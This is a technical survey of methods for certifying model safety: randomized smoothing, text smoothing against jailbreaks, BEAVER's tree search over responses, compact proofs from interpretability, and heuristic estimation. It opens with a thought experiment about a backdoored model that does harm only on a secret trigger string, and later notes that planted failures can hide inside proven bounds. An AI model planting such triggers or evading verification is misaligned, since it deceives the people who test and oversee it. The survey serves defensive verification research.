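A thought experiment shows how much the first loss can matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly on every prompt except one secret string of 20 tokens, chosen at random from the $10^{100}$ possible with a vocabulary of 100,000. Given that string, the model always does something harmful. Three billion runs without a failure would correctly bound its failure rate on the test distribution, but anyone who knows the string could make it fail at will.

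A procedure that only runs the model gets the same results from this model as from a harmless one, unless it happens to try the secret string. With $n$ runs, the chance of that is at most $n/10^{100}$, which is negligible for any feasible $n$. So no such procedure can prove that a model behaves well on every prompt, because one that approved the harmless model would almost always approve this one too.

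### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by certifying a different model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. To label an image $x$, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs $f$ on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. A small change to $x$ barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot much change the share of copies that receive each label, whatever $f$ is.

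Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image within Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With two labels, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

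The proof for two labels looks for the classifier most easily fooled by a given change $\delta$, among all those with the same $p_A$. That classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the centre of the noise by $\delta$ reduces the probability of the first label to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

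which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < R$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16. Since the flat-boundary classifier is consistent with the votes, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 images at radius 1, and their classifier labelled 57% correctly without an attack. The largest LipNeXt model certifies 22.4% at that radius. Smoothing did better because it puts no restrictions on the network inside it. But certifying each image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and the vote probabilities are estimates, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

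Larger radii soon require too many samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sampling bound on $p_A$ limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $6\sigma$ would take about seven billion copies.

With high probability, the smoothing certificate holds for every input within the radius, but only for $g$. Suppose $f$ mislabels a single secret image. The noise almost never reproduces that exact image, so $g$ labels it correctly. But $f$ still mislabels it, and the certificate is worthless to anyone who runs $f$ without the noise.

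### Limits in high dimension

The radius in the formula is a Euclidean distance. If an attacker can change every colour value by a small amount, the Euclidean size of the change grows with the square root of the number of values, $d$. For a standard ImageNet picture, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 therefore protects against changes of only 0.003 per value, or about three-quarters of a level on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

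Other kinds of noise do little better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that the per-value radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$ for any symmetric, continuous noise of fixed variance drawn independently for each value. For the votes in the example, their bound allows at most about three times the Gaussian radius. Blum, Dick and colleagues extend the limit to every noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). They conclude that, as $d$ grows, the noise needed for a fixed per-value radius eventually drowns out the image.

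These limits have two qualifications. First, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable. Second, the limits apply only to methods that use nothing but the vote probabilities. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) notes that collecting more information about $f$ can give better certificates, though one such method was 100 times slower.

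### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so researchers delete or hide tokens at random. The certified radius is then measured in changed tokens, as in *CluCERT* (2025).

A lemma by Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, shows how this works. Suppose the smoothed model sees only $k$ of a prompt's $N$ tokens, chosen at random, and an attacker changes $r$ of the $N$. The model sees none of the changed tokens with probability

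$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

In those cases the model receives the same input as before the attack, so the attack can reduce the share of votes for refusing by at most $1-\rho$. If the model refused on every partial view of the original prompt, the majority still refuses as long as $\rho$ is above one half. With 100 tokens of which the model sees 10, $\rho$ is 0.52 for six changes and 0.47 for seven, so the guarantee can cover at most six changes. The model must also recognize a dangerous request from a tenth of its tokens.

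Hiding less than half of the tokens in each view cannot certify even one changed token, because any certificate must allow for a model that misbehaves whenever it sees one particular token. The share of views containing that token equals the share of the prompt visible in each view, so the misbehavior is outvoted when 10% is visible but wins the vote when 70% is. Cheng and colleagues report certificates with 70% of the tokens visible, but these are not valid because their theorem states a weaker condition than their proof establishes.

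*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens. Two texts that share most of their words in the same order often shrink to the same fragment, so the method's certificates also cover insertions and deletions. It deletes a larger share of tokens from longer texts, because they can lose more and stay recognizable. On text classification tasks, adapting the deletion rate to length increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, 30 orders of magnitude is only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by a few million.

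Smoothing also needs a small set of labels to vote on, whereas chatbots produce free text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the judge, to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. The method adds noise only to the image that accompanies a prompt, so its certificates cover only changes to the image. The paper shows that a judge with an error rate below one half does not invalidate the certificate, because random errors pull the observed vote towards an even split. This result assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. A judge that regularly classifies one kind of harmful answer as harmless can make the certificate false.

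They also argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with little loss. But at the same confidence, the largest possible radius shrinks from about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 samples to $1.5\sigma$ with 100.

Some guarantees for chatbots rest on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability measured on known attacks, so its guarantee may not apply to new kinds of attack.

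### BEAVER and the tree of responses

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can respond to the same prompt in many ways. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the response to a given prompt has a stated property. These bounds hold with certainty, but only for the prompts that someone has listed.

BEAVER builds a tree with the empty response at its root. Each branch adds one token, and an end token completes a response. One forward pass on a partial response gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that the model starts its response with those tokens. When a response is complete, an automatic checker checks whether it satisfies the property.

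At any point, the tips of the tree account for all the probability. Some are complete responses that satisfy the property, some are complete responses that violate it, and the rest are unresolved. If $P$ is the probability that a response satisfies the property, then

$$\text{satisfying} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \text{satisfying} + \text{unresolved},$$

where each word stands for the total probability of those tips. The gap between the bounds is exactly the unresolved probability, and the search can stop at any time with valid bounds.

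In an example from the paper, a user asks a toy model for a command that lists files. A response violates the property if it contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The first pass assigns a probability of 0.60 to `ls`, 0.15 to `echo` and 0.12 to `rm`, and smaller probabilities to other tokens. The search then continues as follows.

| Forward passes | Newly resolved responses | Bounds on $P$ |
|---|---|---|
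| 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) satisfy | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `echo ~` (0.10) satisfies | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) violates | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved tip and stops when every unresolved tip has a probability of at most $\epsilon$, a tolerance the user chooses (0.08 in the example). Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches this point in fewer forward passes. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so every method must expand all partial responses with probabilities above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER expands no others.

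The theorem measures progress only by the largest unresolved tip, and many tiny tips can still add up to a wide gap. Other rules can also settle more prompts if they run longer. On one set of coding prompts, a rule that favours branches where it has already found violations settled 178 of 300, compared with 157 for BEAVER's rule, but used 30% more forward passes.

BEAVER uses two shortcuts to make the search practical. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, BEAVER closes the branch as soon as the violation appears. In the example, this would rule out `rm` and `chmod` at once and reduce the upper bound to 0.83. BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid. An earlier method, from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), restricts the model to its most likely tokens,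 so its results apply to that restricted model.

### What BEAVER proved about models of up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task. Most of the prompts' system messages pressed the model to misbehave, so the results do not describe ordinary use. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky or safe and how many it left undecided.

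| Model | Toxicity: risky | Safe | Open | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

The number of parameters affects how much compute each forward pass takes but not the size of the tree, so the method worked on the largest model without difficulty. With 32 prompts running at once, each toxicity or coding prompt took about two minutes.

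For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky, while a method based on sampling certified 34 and used more than four times as many forward passes. That method draws whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds are also certain. The statistical test described at the start of this section would do much better than this method. If a prompt produces toxic text half the time, 20 sampled responses will typically include about ten toxic ones. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of seeing ten or more is about one in 140,000. Those 20 responses take at most 640 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 511 per prompt. To show at 95% confidence that a prompt is safe by this definition, 29 responses are enough if none are toxic. On prompts like these, BEAVER's main advantage is certainty, which has to justify the cases it leaves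 undecided.

Even these bounds are not fully certain, because the toxicity checker is a trained classifier and its mistakes carry over to them. The computed token probabilities also vary slightly between runs, enough to change the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts.

Proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky. A toxic beginning can be enough to classify all its continuations as toxic, but harmless responses have to be completed one by one, and there are many ways to phrase a refusal. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled the chains and computed bounds only for the answers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's output, 301 chains included a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe.

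Longer responses make this much worse. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, the most likely response of 32 tokens would have a probability of 0.034, while one of 500 tokens would have a probability of about $10^{-23}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the setting for the toxicity and coding tests, the search could not complete any response of more than about 66 tokens. Reducing $\epsilon$ narrows the gap slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but took 28 times as many forward passes.

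Making sampling less random shrinks the tree. With a temperature of 0.7 and common limits on unlikely tokens, 9 of the 300 coding prompts for Qwen3-4B stayed open, compared with 144 without these settings. Those results hold only if the model runs with the same settings.

If the secret prompt from the thought experiment is on the list, BEAVER can expose the harmful behaviour. If it isn't, all the certificates can be correct without revealing anything about that behaviour. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results beyond the listed prompts by sampling. They drew their toxicity prompts at random from a population of 5,000, and conclude with 95% confidence that at least 89.5% of that population is risky for Llama-3.3-70B. This has the same weakness as any other sampling bound, because one secret prompt barely changes the percentage.

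BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities. The developer and anyone else with the weights can compute these, but customers who only receive text cannot.

### One-sided bounds on rare harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. They add the exact probability of each one they find to a lower bound on the chance of harm. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

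The search uses the model's internal activations to find rare responses. Nazeri and colleagues average the activations for 64 harmful responses, subtract the average for 64 harmless ones, and use the result as a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable branches whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound stays valid.

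In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to make an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three forbidden terms. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the probability of a harmful response could be anywhere from 0 to 5.2% at 95% confidence. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$. If that were the true rate, sampling would need about seven million responses to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

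Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with roughly similar budgets. On toxicity, their version of the search certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The comparison favours BEAVER because the test was whether the probability of harm exceeds 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for probabilities thousands of times smaller.

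A lower bound also does not show how common the harm is. In the explosives experiment, the proven minimum and the upper limit from sampling differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

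## Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Running a model covers only the inputs tried, and bounding it layer by layer works poorly except on small input sets. Another option is to work out which algorithm the weights implement and use it in the proof. Knowing the structure of a 3-XOR system makes an enormous proof short, and trained networks may have useful structure too. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this structure by reverse-engineering weights into algorithms that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests whether understanding a model in this way can shorten a proof about all of its inputs.

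### Measuring a proof

Gross and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy over a whole set of inputs is at least some number $b$. Each proof combines a program that computes $b$ from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short and works for every model of the same design, so the length of the proof is essentially the program's running time, which they measure in arithmetic operations. This length doesn't include the time researchers spend working out the explanation. Tightness is $b$ divided by the true accuracy.

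Some proofs need no understanding of the model. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, and running the model on every input gives the exact figure. For a perfect model, the proven bound rises linearly with the number of inputs run, so running half of them proves that accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation is useful to the extent that it gives a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

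### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task, called Max-of-K, is to read $K$ whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments, $K$ is four and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$ or about 16.8 million possible inputs. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no ReLU units and no layer normalization, and it has 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random seeds. They answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly on average.

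The model reads off its answer at the last position, where it gives each number from 0 to 63 a score. Two parts of the attention head do most of the work:

- The attention scores rise with the size of the number, almost regardless of what the last number is. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4.
- The head copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's output score above the others by about 22 on average.

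A direct path from the last number to the output and the effects of position are both small.

On the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 40, about 23% to 39, and almost none to the others. Copying then puts 40 ahead of 39 by about $(0.77 - 0.23) \times 22$, or 12. The direct path, with entries of about 2.5, is too weak to reverse that lead.

### From every sequence to every triple

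The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and takes about $2^{47}$ operations, by Gross and colleagues' estimate. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average.

Suppose the last number is $q$, the largest is $m$, and the other two are $a$ and $b$. Leave position aside for now. A wrong answer beats $m$ only if its average advantage over $m$ is positive. Multiplying by the softmax denominator turns this average into a sum with a separate term for each number:

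$$F + h(a) + h(b) > 0,$$

where $F$ collects the terms for $m$ and $q$. But

$$F + h(a) + h(b) = \tfrac12\big(F + 2h(a)\big) + \tfrac12\big(F + 2h(b)\big),$$

and the two brackets are the sums for the inputs $(m,a,a,q)$ and $(m,b,b,q)$. If the model gets both of those right, neither bracket is positive for any wrong answer, so it also gets $(m,a,b,q)$ right.

Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. The proof assumes the worst possible order for each set of numbers and computes the model's component matrices once instead of rerunning the model. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size $v$, which is 64 here. This cubic proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

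The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For $K = 20$, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes $2^{29}$ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%. For $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, it guarantees at least 94.1% and 91.4%.

### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

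A proof that takes fewer than $v^3$ steps cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to rely more on the explanation of the mechanism. Because attention rises steadily with a number's size, the proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case, covering them all with the worst case among them. It can also bound the direct path separately from the copying.

Bounding terms separately can make the total bound much looser. Suppose one term is 10 when the largest number is 40 and −10 when it is 41, and another term has the opposite values. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −20, because the minimums occur at different largest numbers. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the calculation of the other. This change alone raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

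The table shows averages over the 151 models, whose internal vectors have length $d = 32$. "Attention" refers to the matrix of attention scores.

| Proof | Growth of cost | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
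| Low-rank attention and direct path | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The last three rows save no computation in practice on a model this small. As models grow, they reduce the computation needed to check particular components, but the computation for the copying part still scales as $v^2d$ because Gross and colleagues found no short way to bound it.

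They wrote 102 proof strategies in total: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants that combine different ways of handling each component. They also applied their strategies to 604 more models with other values of $K$.

### Whether understanding predicts length

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. Brute force uses no assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$, and the shorter proofs $2^{12}$ to $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained, partly because proof length and the count of free numbers both depend on how many cases the proof checks one by one.

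The link between tightness and faithfulness is more informative, because it comes from comparing different models under the same proof. Some strategies approximate the attention scores by a rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This approximation fits some of the 151 models better than others. For one group of these strategies, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

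When all strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and more understanding goes with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox. Explanations that compress the model more also discard more of it, so the shortest proofs have the loosest bounds even when each explanation is good for its length.

### Structureless noise

The rank-one approximation shows why the shortest proofs lose so much. Let $M$ be the table of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head may attend to. Then

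$$M = \sigma\,u v^\top + R.$$

The entries of $u$ are nearly constant and those of $v$ rise with the size of the number, so the first term corresponds to the explanation that larger numbers get more attention. This term is a very accurate approximation of $M$, since its strength $\sigma$ is about 7,800 and the next-largest component has strength 13.

The residual $R$ looks like random noise. In the podcast episode *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), lead researcher Jason Gross said that deleting it probably improves the model. By the usual standards of interpretability, $R$ therefore does nothing, but a proof still has to bound its worst-case effect.

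$M$ is a product of four matrices. In the model they examined most closely, Gross and colleagues removed the leading parts of all four and studied the noise, which is the product of what was left. The noise can cause errors by changing the difference between two scores in the same row. The true maximum change is 1.85. Each step up in size adds about 7 to a number's score in the same units, so the noise is harmless. But finding the true maximum requires multiplying the matrices. The table compares it with bounds from other methods.

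| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers and inspect the result | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply three, then bound the last step | 5.67 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector. For the four leftovers, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, with a product of about 30. Taking the difference between two entries of a row corresponds to multiplying by a vector of length $\sqrt2$, which raises the bound to about 43. As with the random layers discussed earlier, multiplying each matrix's worst case gives far more than the true value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is quicker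 to compute but much looser. It gives a bound of 2,732, which exceeds the whole difference in score between 0 and 63, about 440.

When the bound on the noise rose from 5.67 to 97, the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove for this model fell from 63.5% to 29.3%, even though the explanation stayed the same. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors do not compound. If so, better interpretability alone would not tighten the bound.

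Here one can simply multiply the matrices. Gross told Filan that this would be feasible even in large networks if there were no nonlinear operations between the matrices, but that a proof must consider all the ways those operations might behave.

### Opening up a ReLU layer

The Max-of-K models have no ReLU layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a ReLU layer with 512 units in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. The transformer has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent each number as an angle on a circle, but they had checked the ReLU layer only by trying inputs.

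Yip and colleagues found that most units respond mainly to one frequency, meaning one speed at which the angle turns as the number grows. Each unit also has a preferred angle $\phi$ on the input side and almost exactly twice that angle on the output side. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the units for frequency $k$ then approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

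The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each unit contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. At the frequency Yip and colleagues plot, neighbouring angles are 0.054 radians apart on average, so roughly 116 rectangles fit around the circle.

This turns a question about a ReLU layer into one about the error of a numerical integral. That error is at most the steepest slope of the curve times a quantity that depends only on the rectangles' positions and widths. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of units plus 59, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues report that the bounds are tight enough to be informative and that another 150 transformers have the same structure.

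Gross, however, told Filan that the bounds were rather bad. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and the errors mostly cancel. Nobody has explained why they cancel in the trained models, so the proof has to add up the errors.

### Proofs that catch wrong explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried the approach on a more general task. A group operation combines two elements into a third, as when two reshufflings of a set of objects, done in turn, amount to a single reshuffling. Earlier papers had claimed to explain how networks learn group operations, but Wu and colleagues found structure those explanations had missed. Their own account gave informative bounds for a large fraction of the models they studied. Many of the models for which the bounds failed did not work in the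 proposed way.

This is good evidence that compact proofs can test an explanation, since many of the failed proofs pointed to models that really were different. But a proof can also fail when the explanation is right, because the noise is too hard to bound.

### A language model with 33 million parameters

Researchers devised all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a procedure that could apply to any model with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that encodes a model's activations at many layers as a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations at every layer from that list.

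The proof treats the reconstruction as if it were the model, then bounds the difference. If the error at one layer is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error at the next is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $\delta_l$ is the new error from applying the layer to reconstructed activations. To avoid calculating $\delta_l$ separately for every input, the method assumes that each unit in a feed-forward layer responds to its strongest feature and counts the other features as error.

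The test model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple stories, and its crosscoder had 1,536 features. The bound for a single feed-forward layer was informative, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a unit's total feature input, so most of the input counted as error. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The trade-off looked similar in other language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, though those tests covered only the crosscoders and produced no proofs.

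Even a perfect crosscoder might not shorten the proof. Gross estimated in the interview that checking interactions takes about as many forward passes as there are pairs of features. With 1,536 features, that is 2.4 million passes, so running the model would be quicker on any dataset with fewer tokens than that. When Filan asked how much compute the two approaches need for realistic models, Gross had not worked it out and said the method might save nothing.

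### Proof length as a grade for explanations

Gross told Filan that he started out wanting proofs about networks, but came to see them mainly as a way to grade interpretability. A grading method needs to be hard to cheat. Causal scrubbing, an established test, randomizes the parts of a network that are irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour survives. The explanation that every part matters passes perfectly, because nothing is randomized. If explanations are instead scored by how briefly they describe the behaviour, a short, true statement like "it outputs the largest number" scores well even though it leaves out how the network does it.

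Neither explanation shortens the proof. The first gives a proof as long as brute force, and the second gives no way to connect the weights with the claim except by brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of interpretability, therefore describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The test could also be useful if AI systems produce the explanations, because a checker can grade a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

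The proof compresses the computation over all inputs, not the network itself. A crosscoder can therefore help even if it has more features than the model has dimensions, as long as it reduces the work needed for each input. Ideally, the number of operations would be close to the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, whereas brute force requires their product.

By this standard, Gross said, current interpretability does very badly. But the standard tests two things at once, because a proof has to establish both how the algorithm gets the right answer and that these particular weights carry it out. In the work on group operations, Gross said, checking the idealized algorithm took very little computation, and almost all of the proof dealt with error terms. Researchers may therefore understand the algorithm and still score badly because their tools for bounding noise are poor.

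### Objections, and Gross's replies

The models with informative proofs are tiny and perform tasks that have exact mathematical answers. Gross replied that the techniques for bounding error terms in Max-of-K had carried over almost unchanged to modular addition and group operations. He also expects language models to treat many inputs alike, such as two capitalizations of the same word, which would let a proof merge those cases. But he thinks most explanations more complicated than that would make the bound vacuous. He does not expect proofs about deployed models as they are to do more than run the model and skip near-duplicate inputs.

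Average accuracy is also a weak safety property. The cubic proof covers every possible input but guarantees only 95.3% accuracy. The model actually fails on about 13,000 inputs, but the proof allows for about 790,000 failures, and one deliberately planted failure could easily go unnoticed among those. Gross answered that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so the same strategy can give rare cases more weight or try to prove that no failure exists. He conceded that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

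Filan also asked how a bound on a model's average performance could rule out a rare catastrophe. Gross suggested proving a crude property over a very broad set of inputs, for example that a second model never classifies the output as dangerous. He argued that the second model need not be very reliable, because a sufficiently short proof would reveal the mechanisms behind the behaviour, and people could then judge the mechanisms directly. This approach depends heavily on finding such a proof. Filan said the argument had made him more pessimistic about finding one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

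The noise problem is harder to solve, because proofs based on an almost exactly right explanation still failed because of the residual in the attention scores. Gross's main proposal is to change the model. Further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose. Where noise comes from components that are useful elsewhere, one might replace vectors that happen to be nearly perpendicular with vectors chosen systematically, so that their overlaps are easy to bound. He sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs this way, but expects it to be difficult and worth doing only where the stakes are very high. For most critical uses, he would rather have an AI write a simpler program and prove that program correct. He is also interested in proving what one can about the structured part of a network and estimating the noise by sampling, though this would no longer give a guarantee.

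## Estimates that give up proof

A proof about a network must allow for the worst combination of small errors, including the structureless noise that loosened the bounds in the shortest Max-of-K proofs. Someone willing to accept an estimate can instead assume that these errors mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 errors are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Their sum is typically about 100 in size, the square root of 10,000, and it exceeds 500 less than once in 100,000 tries. A sound bound must allow for a sum of 10,000, because all the errors could have the same sign.

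This gain depends heavily on independence. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the sum would typically be about 1,000. A good estimator therefore has to assume independence except where it finds a correlation.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes building a theory of estimates that come without proof. Its starting rule is to estimate the average of a product $XY$ as the average of $X$ times the average of $Y$, unless someone points out a relationship between $X$ and $Y$.

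Number theorists already reason this way. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by two. But the events are slightly related. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

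The same rule gives the same first estimate for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, where it fails completely because one of the two numbers is always even. Until someone notices this, the rule assigns probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. Its probabilities account for chance but not for connections that someone may have overlooked.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts nothing until it has a complete proof, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer, and each new argument can change that answer. They list six properties a good estimator should have, including that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and that given a proof that a quantity is never negative,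 the estimate should not be negative. They knew of no estimator with all six.

### Cumulant propagation

Their main worked example carries a description of a probability distribution through a computation, much as interval propagation carries ranges. The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures a three-way relationship that pairwise covariances miss:

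$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X - \mathbb{E}X)(Y - \mathbb{E}Y)(Z - \mathbb{E}Z)\big].$$

Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ and presumes the rest are zero. This extends the presumption of independence, because a cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two independent groups. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants of order three and above are zero, so $K = 2$ amounts to treating every layer as Gaussian.

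Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, adapted the method to neural networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network like the ones defined at the start.) For a ReLU network with $K = 2$, it works as follows:

1. Start with the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs.
2. At a weight matrix $W$, replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step adds no error.
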